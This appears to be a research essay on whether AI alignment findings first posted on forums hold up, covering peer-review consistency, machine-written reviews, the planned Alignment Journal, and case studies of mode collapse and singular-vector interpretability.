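Researchers can also gain standing without review. In a forum discussion, one author reported that a paper's preprint had 97 citations and the peer-reviewed version only seven. The author could remember only one person, on the EA Forum, objecting that the preprint had not been reviewed. The citation counts suggest that readers in this field don't usually wait for a conference before using a result, though people may just cite whichever version they read first.

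### Comments, votes and expert judgement

The Alignment Forum's founders had preferred a forum to a journal, and a neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong went further, saying that other fields should do the same. The neuroscientist wrote that readers get far more analysis in the same amount of time on a forum, because its comments are public, while experts discuss journal articles in private. Tags could separate rigorous work from quick notes, the neuroscientist argued, and nobody would have to wait months for a reviewer.

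The refusal post is a good example for this side because readers challenged its novelty and reproduced its effect within days. The grokking post is a weaker example because no commenter reported rerunning its notebook. In *An Alignment Journal*, the organisers of the planned journal describe forum feedback as extremely uneven, since a few works attract deep scrutiny and most get no deep expert review.

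People who doubt that comments can replace review tend to worry about expertise. A LessWrong post listed one alignment researcher among those who wanted more review in the field, but the researcher replied that this overstated their enthusiasm. The researcher expected forum reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a project was worth doing. The researcher thought comments on the details would help authors more, but that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge those details. The researcher gave technical feedback mostly in private, and guessed that making it public would take about ten times as much work.

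Another participant objected that reviewers don't have to be more competent than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. The researcher accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many problems. The objection is a good one, and the forum's record partly supports it. The commenter who suspected something odd in the sparse autoencoder loss only had to find one of Sharkey and colleagues' results strange, which didn't require knowing more about the method than they did.

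A philosopher who wrote about research in the effective altruism movement in 2023 complained instead that commenters can't make an author revise anything. They comment after publication, and nobody chose them for their expertise. The forum's rules give commenters no power to force revisions, but in practice they sometimes have it. Arditi and colleagues didn't have to add a related-work section, but they would have looked bad if they had refused.

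Votes are much worse evidence of quality than comments. When Hendrycks complained about the missing citation, his comment quickly fell to −18, although the authors later accepted that the earlier paper was relevant. Readers may have been voting on his tone or on his claim that the two results were the same. Either way, anyone who judged the complaint by its score would have ignored the part that was right.

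Others see peer review mainly as a gate or a signal. In another forum discussion, a physicist with several peer-reviewed papers said that the only useful feedback from all those reviews was about a typo in an equation, and that the rest was about whether to accept the papers. The physicist later became more open to peer review, partly because a personal request to review something would be more motivating than an open invitation to comment.

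A doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought peer review was valuable because policymakers and funders cannot check technical work themselves and need some way to tell which claims have survived informed criticism. The student advised them to rely on peer-reviewed work, and advised researchers to look into promising claims wherever they appear. On this view, someone who repeatedly fails to get an idea through review should be reluctant to build much on it.

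Much of this disagreement comes from having different readers in mind. A specialist who doubted the modular-addition result could train the same network in about 20 minutes and would learn far more from that than from ICLR's acceptance of the paper. A grant-maker with no background in machine learning could not do this and might reasonably look for the conference's name. How useful that name is depends on how consistently conferences decide which papers to accept.

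### How consistent conference decisions are

In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees to see how often the committees would agree. Alina Beygelzimer and three colleagues ran a variant of the experiment when they chaired the conference in 2021. As they explained in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), submissions had grown more than fivefold to over 9,000 a year, and they wanted to know whether decisions had become less consistent.

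The committees had not become less consistent, but they were not very consistent to begin with. They disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to figures in *The Review Lottery* (2026).

These percentages sound low because two committees that each reject most submissions will agree on most of them. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of the same 1,000 papers. The table compares a 23% disagreement rate with what would happen if both committees chose at random.

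| | Disagreement of 23% | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 135 | about 62 |
| Only one committee accepts | 230 | about 375 |
| Both committees reject | 635 | about 562 |

In this example, a paper that one committee accepted has a 54% chance of being accepted by the other (135 out of 250), compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected (115 out of 750). Acceptance is therefore informative, but different reviewers would have rejected nearly half of the accepted papers.

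Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that decisions would become more arbitrary if NeurIPS accepted a smaller share of papers, while accepting somewhat more would make little difference. If the same applies to ICLR, the modular-addition paper's "top 25%" label is probably less reliable than the decision to accept it, because the label required a finer distinction. *The Review Lottery* suggests that ICLR's decisions are about as noisy as those of NeurIPS. It used ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the 2021 NeurIPS result.

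For the same reason, rejection is weak evidence that a finding is wrong. The original paper's apparent failure to get into a conference is little reason to doubt activation addition, particularly when later experiments have tested the method directly. Consistent decisions can also be wrong. Two committees might accept the same paper without noticing a mistake in it, and the NeurIPS experiments were not designed to detect that.

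### Reviewer load and machine-written reviews

Conferences have grown much larger since the first of these papers were reviewed. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and the 2026 conference had 17,886 reviewers. If each paper gets three reviews, that is about four reviews per person. Many of the reviewers had to take part, because ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's submissions.

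Some reviewers now use language models in their reviewing. For ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
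| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Reviewers who admitted breaking the policy | 22.5% | 36.5% |

The near-identical decisions are less reassuring because many reviewers ignored the ban, so the experiment compared two policies rather than reviews written with and without a language model. The extent of the rule-breaking is uncertain. Detectors often mistake human writing that a model has polished for machine writing, which would make the human share look too low. The admissions come from an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, and people who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer.

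Estimates for ICLR are rougher. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an industry analysis, not peer-reviewed, which estimated that about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully machine-written. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models might have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. The papers in this report were reviewed between 2022 and 2024, when machine-written reviews were probably less common. What reviewers contributed to them may be a poor guide to what an author can expect in 2026.

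Language models might also make reviews better. In the trial where only one of 79 human reviews caught the inserted flaw, GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. Kim and colleagues also describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts and 27% of them revised their reviews. The revised versions were longer and more informative. Using a model to check human reviews seems safer than using it to replace them, though more informative reviews are not necessarily more accurate.

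### The Alignment Journal

Some alignment researchers have decided to set up their own venue, the Alignment Journal. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. In April 2026 they published the journal's planned features, several of which respond to the weaknesses described above.

The journal intends to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. A possible starting formula in *An Alignment Journal* has these parts:

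- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a public summary of the paper

The base payment for reviewing a 20-page paper is $500. A reviewer earns $600 for an adequate review delivered a week early, and 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early if they also write the summary. The organisers tried a simpler version on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, for about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies, so paying only for the first report may not keep reviewers engaged.

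Editors will also announce submissions and let researchers volunteer to review them, which borrows one of the forum's strengths. Reviewers will know who wrote the paper, but the authors will not know who is reviewing it. If the journal accepts the paper, it will normally publish the reviewers' names. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors can publish the discussion. *An Alignment Journal* calls these arrangements tentative. The journal would also let reviewers use language models freely, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce.

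The most original feature is the public summary, or "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' abstract and covers a paper's weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. In one from the ODYSSEY trial, Daniel Herrmann told readers of a decision theory paper that its theorems rested on strong assumptions and that its proofs might disappoint anyone hoping for new mathematics. A reviewer abstract might have helped readers of the refusal paper by explaining that steering vectors came from earlier research, which many still do not realise.

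*The Alignment Journal* lists eight senior editors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. They make the scholarly decisions, while seven advisers, among them Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, have no editorial duties. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year. As of early October 2026, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone later in the month. It does not appear to have published any papers or announced any decisions.

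It may therefore not face its first tests for some time. One is whether it can handle a large number of poor submissions. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and, as far as he knows, has avoided this problem because its editors reject weak papers before sending them to reviewers.

The new journal's editors would probably reject most of the papers in the table on the same basis. They want claims that would still matter if any particular model disappeared. They will reject interpretability papers that only report findings about a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The refusal paper, which was presented as an existence proof, would have trouble meeting that standard, and so would an audit of under-trained tokens. A general theory of why networks learn waves would have a better chance.

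The journal welcomes refutations of published results, so a paper like Stander and colleagues', which challenged an earlier account of how networks combine permutations, might qualify. But when the organisers first announced the project, one of them said they did not yet plan to accept replications of experiments. Under that policy, a group that repeated the refusal experiment on 2026 models and got the same result would have to publish it elsewhere.

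## Why these results held up and some other forum claims did not

Explaining why these findings succeeded requires comparing them with claims that fared worse. If all the successful findings came with public code, for example, the code may have helped, or most forum posts may include code anyway.

Two posts from November 2022 are a useful comparison because both came from Conjecture, whose researchers posted the first sparse autoencoder report a month later. The first post attributed a real effect to the wrong cause. The second made a broad claim about transformer weights that later work has only partly supported.

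### Mode collapse and the wrong cause

On 8 November 2022, a researcher using the name janus posted Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The title originally ended with "due to RLHF". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards replies that the second scores highly.

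janus compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with the older base model davinci. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The newer model strongly preferred 97. Over a range of prompts, it gave its favourite number a probability of between about 10% and 70%.

Entropy measures this kind of variety. For outputs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If all 101 numbers are equally likely, the entropy is 6.7 bits. If one number has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, it falls to 2.9 bits.

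Some people suggested that the training had only lowered the model's temperature. janus tested this by raising the temperature to 1.4, which made little difference, and then to 1.9, which soon turned the text into nonsense. Until the nonsense began, the model still gave its stock answer. When janus changed words partway through a reply, the model usually adapted to the change and then drifted back to almost the same ending.

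These tests were good evidence that text-davinci-002 had lost variety, but they did not test whether RLHF was the reason, because janus could not retrain the model another way. On 19 November, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said that OpenAI did not use RLHF for this model. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks.

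janus had talked about the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the assumption. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus guessed that the silence of people who seemed likely to know had come to feel like confirmation. The supposed cause was also plausible, since reinforcement learning often reduces variety.

In March 2023, another Conjecture researcher tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two trained models.

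The researcher also retested a story in which janus had noticed the narrator repeatedly walking out near the beginning. The old base model did much the same thing. A character left in six of its first ten continuations, and another three continuations got stuck repeating themselves. The temperature was only 0.3, which reduces variety in any model, but the result still shows that an odd pattern in one model means little until somebody has checked the other for it.

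A commenter argued that the retest had measured the wrong thing. janus had described an OpenAI model that was trained too hard to write positive text and ended up steering every story towards a wedding party. Suppose such a model chooses between two equally likely words at each of 20 points. It has one bit of entropy at each choice and can write about a million different stories, yet every one of them may end at a wedding. Entropy measured one token at a time would not show that the endings were the same. The researcher had tried to compare the meanings of whole replies, but gave up because the method rated similar replies as far apart.

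The researcher also conceded that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the post, showed that RLHF had made the model overconfident in its answers. Later evidence mostly supports janus on the effect. An analysis of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models found that mode collapse increased in successive versions of GPT-3. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the loss of variety as a common side effect of RLHF and instruction tuning, and the *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* includes a 2025 paper on reducing it.

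The effect has therefore held up, and RLHF probably does cause it in some models. But text-davinci-002 was never evidence for that, and janus's original title was wrong about this model regardless of how later RLHF models behaved.

### Singular vectors and a broad title

On 28 November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black posted a way to read a transformer's weights without running the model. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of weights M as a sum:

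M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along a direction u, multiplies it by a number σ, and writes the result along another direction v. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Millidge and Black compared each v with the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and listed the tokens with the highest dot products.

In one attention head of GPT-2 medium, different directions produced lists of words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Millidge and Black called such directions "highly interpretable" in their title. To find out how common such directions were, the researchers spent about six hours labelling 960 directions from the neuron layers by hand. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of the tokens on its list shared a theme. They then had GPT-3 label directions in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found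 a theme in about 70–80% of them.

Hand labeling and GPT-3 labeling both found clearer themes in later layers. In the hand labels, the largest direction was usually meaningless and themes became less clear among the smaller ones, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. They also warned that GPT-3 tended to invent themes, which a second round of checking only partly corrected.

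The researchers also tried their method on tables of random numbers and found no themes, so the method does not find them in everything. When they deleted a direction associated with fire, the probability of the word "fire" fell more than it did when they deleted other directions from the same attention head. But deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other parts of the network do similar work.

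One reader pointed out that the same decomposition finds themes in a simple table of how often each word appears in each document. A themed list may therefore show only that certain words tend to occur together. The random tables could not rule this out because they contain no information about language.

In an independent check the following year, Raul Molina decomposed the attention heads in three layers of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 heads per layer (*Traveling Words*, 2023).

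| Layer | Heads with a recognisable theme | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0 of 12 | None |
| 5 | 1 of 12 | Politics and chemistry |
| 11 (last) | 9 of 12 | Jobs, place names, punctuation |

Molina also judged the lists by eye, and whole heads are not directly comparable with single directions. Still, a result of 10 heads out of 36 falls well short of showing a general property of transformer weights. The result does fit Millidge and Black's own finding that themes become clearer in later layers.

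Other researchers have found similar structure elsewhere. In the comments, Davis Brown reported that directions in image-recognition networks were sometimes easier to interpret than neurons, and that the largest direction was again the least clear. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) covers the last four layers of CLIP, a model that links images and text. One direction in those layers matched shades of red, and another matched winter scenes. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, an ICML paper, reports interpretable directions in neuron layers.

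The strongest support comes from tests of what the directions do. In *Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS paper, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) trained a mask that kept as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. A small set was enough on standard tasks, and a single attention head could perform several functions using different directions. They could also shift a prediction between "he" and "she" by changing the strength of particular directions. They acknowledge that some directions are still hard to interpret.

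*Small Singular Values Matter*, also from NeurIPS, qualifies the idea in another way. Millidge and Black had suggested that a network might not use its smallest directions, or might use them only for obscure patterns. The later analysis compared trained weights with what chance would produce and found signs of learning among the smallest directions as well as the largest, so a researcher who examines only the largest would miss some of what the network has learned.

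Millidge and Black's method is still in use. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) applies it to individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes decomposing weights this way as an active line of research. The effect has also held up, but the claim now applies mainly to some directions in some layers. Later papers cite the forum post itself, which suggests that Millidge and Black never turned it into a paper.

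### Six possible causes

The table compares these two posts with the three forum-first results that held up best. It describes the original posts, before anyone had improved the evidence for a paper.

| Possible cause | Modular addition | Glitch tokens | Refusal | Mode collapse | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention that tests the explanation | Yes | No | Yes | No | Weak |
| Public model and code | Yes | Some models | Yes | No | Yes |
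| Several models | A few small ones | Yes | Yes | One main model | Three sizes of GPT-2 |
| Narrow claim with stated limits | For the algorithm | For the cause | Limits, but a broad title | No | Limits, but a broad title |
| Experienced supervision | No formal supervisor | Training programme | Training programme | Informal advice | Company project |
| Effect visible without statistics | Only the grokking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

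Researchers usually tested the results that held up by intervening on the supposed cause, which was less common for the claims that did not. Nanda and Lieberum removed the waves that their proposed algorithm needed, and Arditi and colleagues both added and removed the refusal direction. Either test could have contradicted the explanation. janus varied prompts and temperature but not the training method, which was the supposed cause.

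The glitch-token explanation is the exception, because Rumbelow and Watkins could not retrain the models either. It held up because Land and Bartolo later compared their indicators with OLMo's public training data. A good test of an explanation therefore does not have to be an intervention, but it must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. Interventions also have limits. Turner and his colleagues showed by direct intervention that steering vectors worked on GPT-2 XL, but not how reliably they would work on other prompts.

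Public models and code make errors easier to find, but they don't guarantee that a claim is true. Millidge and Black published a notebook, and readers still had trouble with the details. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool based on the method, results vary between devices and the default settings do not reproduce the original post well. Such instability can arise when two directions have nearly the same σ, because a tiny change in the weights can then mix them.

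Outsiders reproduced the sparse autoencoder report's artificial-data test without Conjecture's private code, so public code is not essential. But nobody outside OpenAI could check how the company had trained text-davinci-002. The day after the 2023 retest appeared, a commenter reported that OpenAI was also removing access to the relevant base model, which would prevent outsiders from repeating the comparison.

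Testing several models helps show how widely a finding holds, provided the models differ in relevant ways. The refusal post covered several families of chat models, which made its claim much harder to dismiss as a quirk of one company's training. Three sizes of GPT-2 are a weaker test because they share a vocabulary, a design and a developer. For mode collapse, one well-chosen extra model would have been more informative than many similar ones, but janus could not test text-davinci-003 because OpenAI had not yet released it.

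The best evidence that narrow claims hold up better comes from comparing claims within the same post. In Nanda and Lieberum's grokking post, the description of the algorithm held up, but the conjecture that phase changes are everywhere remains unproven. Both claims had the same authors, readers and notebook, so supervision and public code cannot explain the difference. The narrow claim was easier to test, and Nanda and Lieberum had tested it more thoroughly.

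A claim can also be so narrow that it holds up too easily. If janus had written only that text-davinci-002 often chooses 97, the post would have needed no correction, but few people would have cared. A fair comparison has to consider how informative each claim would be if true, as well as whether it held up.

How easy an effect was to see does not separate the two groups. The favourite number and the themed word lists were as easy to see as an abrupt refusal, while the modular-addition algorithm was invisible until Nanda and Lieberum applied a Fourier transform. Striking effects probably attract more people to check them, which may improve a claim later, but they can also make a weak explanation more persuasive, as happened with the unconfirmed speculation about " petertodd".

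### What mentoring programmes contribute

Two of the three strongest results came from MATS. Arditi and Obeso also took part in SPAR, another mentoring programme, where they began working with Rimsky on refusal.

Nanda and Gurnee gave guidance, feedback and edits on the refusal project. In his review of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda concluded that a compelling application matters, and called the result "an interesting, hard to fake thing". Experienced mentors may help most by steering newcomers towards questions whose answers are interesting and hard to fake.

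Expert advice did not prevent every problem. The refusal post appeared without a proper account of earlier work, although its mentors knew the field well. The mode collapse post is a clearer example, since janus thanked researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions and still got the training method wrong. Expert advice helps only if the experts know the relevant fact and realise they need to mention it.

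MATS also chooses its participants from a pool of applicants, so some of them would probably have done good work anyway. It is hard to judge the programme's effect from two successes without knowing how many projects led nowhere. Published papers can't settle the question either. In a forum argument about a part-time research camp, someone from the camp said it did not focus on getting participants into selective conferences, and a participant added that they worked about ten hours a week. Comparing the camp's papers with those from a full-time programme would partly measure differences in hours and goals.

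### Selection

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that authors are more likely to turn their strongest posts into papers, and readers are more likely to remember the ones that succeeded. Any feature that helps a post become a paper will then be common among famous successes, even if it has nothing to do with whether the post's claims are right.

Suppose a forum has 100 posts with an intervention and 100 without, and half of the posts in each group are correct. Authors turn 40 of the posts with an intervention and 10 of those without into papers, without knowing which are correct.

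| | With an intervention | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 100 |
| Correct posts | 50 | 50 |
| Posts that become papers | 40 | 10 |
| Correct papers | 20 | 5 |

Claims tested with an intervention are correct half the time, the same rate as claims tested without one. Someone who looked only at the 25 correct papers would wrongly conclude that interventions make a finding much more likely to hold up, because 20 of those papers used one.

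Selection affected the five main cases, because a finding had to become a paper to be included. It also affected the comparison cases. Readers discussed janus's post widely, and Millidge and Black's post had 200 karma points, so other people had reasons to check both posts. An obscure post with the same mistake might still be uncorrected.

Selection cannot easily explain all the differences in how well these results held up. If the five had been chosen only because they succeeded, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders should have held up as well as the modular-addition circuit, and they did not. Selecting whole posts also does not explain why some claims in a post survived while others failed. Authors choose which claims to keep for a paper, but they could not control what other groups found years later.

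The sparse autoencoder report and the singular vector post are especially comparable because Millidge co-wrote both at the same company within weeks. When a reader of the singular vector post suggested looking for more directions than the network has dimensions, the reply was that a parallel project was already trying this. The sparse autoencoder report tested its method on artificial data with a known answer, which gave other researchers something definite to reproduce, while the singular vector post relied mainly on judgements about lists of words. This difference may explain why another team built a conference paper on the report. But a single pair proves little, and the report's method later had problems on real models.

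The most important of the six causes seems to be a test that could have refuted the explanation, followed by a claim narrow enough to test. Public models and code seem to help mainly by letting other people run such tests. This ranking is only a reasonable guess because there are so few cases.

### What a fair test would need

A better study would start from posts, before anyone knew how they turned out:

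1. Take every Alignment Forum post from one year that reports an experiment on a neural network, or a random sample of them.
2. Separate the effect, explanation and scope of each main claim, using the earliest saved version of the post.
3. Record which of the six possible causes are present, using people who do not know what later happened to the claim.
4. After a fixed period, such as three years, look for retests by people outside the original group.
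5. Rerun a random selection of the claims that nobody has retested.

The last step is essential because most posts may never be retested. If outsiders have checked 20 claims out of 100 and 15 held up, the success rate among the checked claims is 75%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, depending on the other 80.

The sample would also have to be much larger than the handful of cases here. If 70% of claims with a certain feature held up, compared with 40% of those without it, a study would need about 40 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Separating the effects of six overlapping causes would take many more claims.

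No published count of this kind seems to exist. The nearest substitutes are LessWrong's Annual Review, which counts votes, and a ranking of 2022 posts by how many other posts link to them. Both measure attention or esteem. One reviewer of *Mysteries of mode collapse* thought its biggest contribution was popularising the phrase "mode collapse", and did not consider its exact details very important. About 50 posts and comments link to it, including a post reporting a failed attempt to reproduce its results, and that link counts as much as any other.
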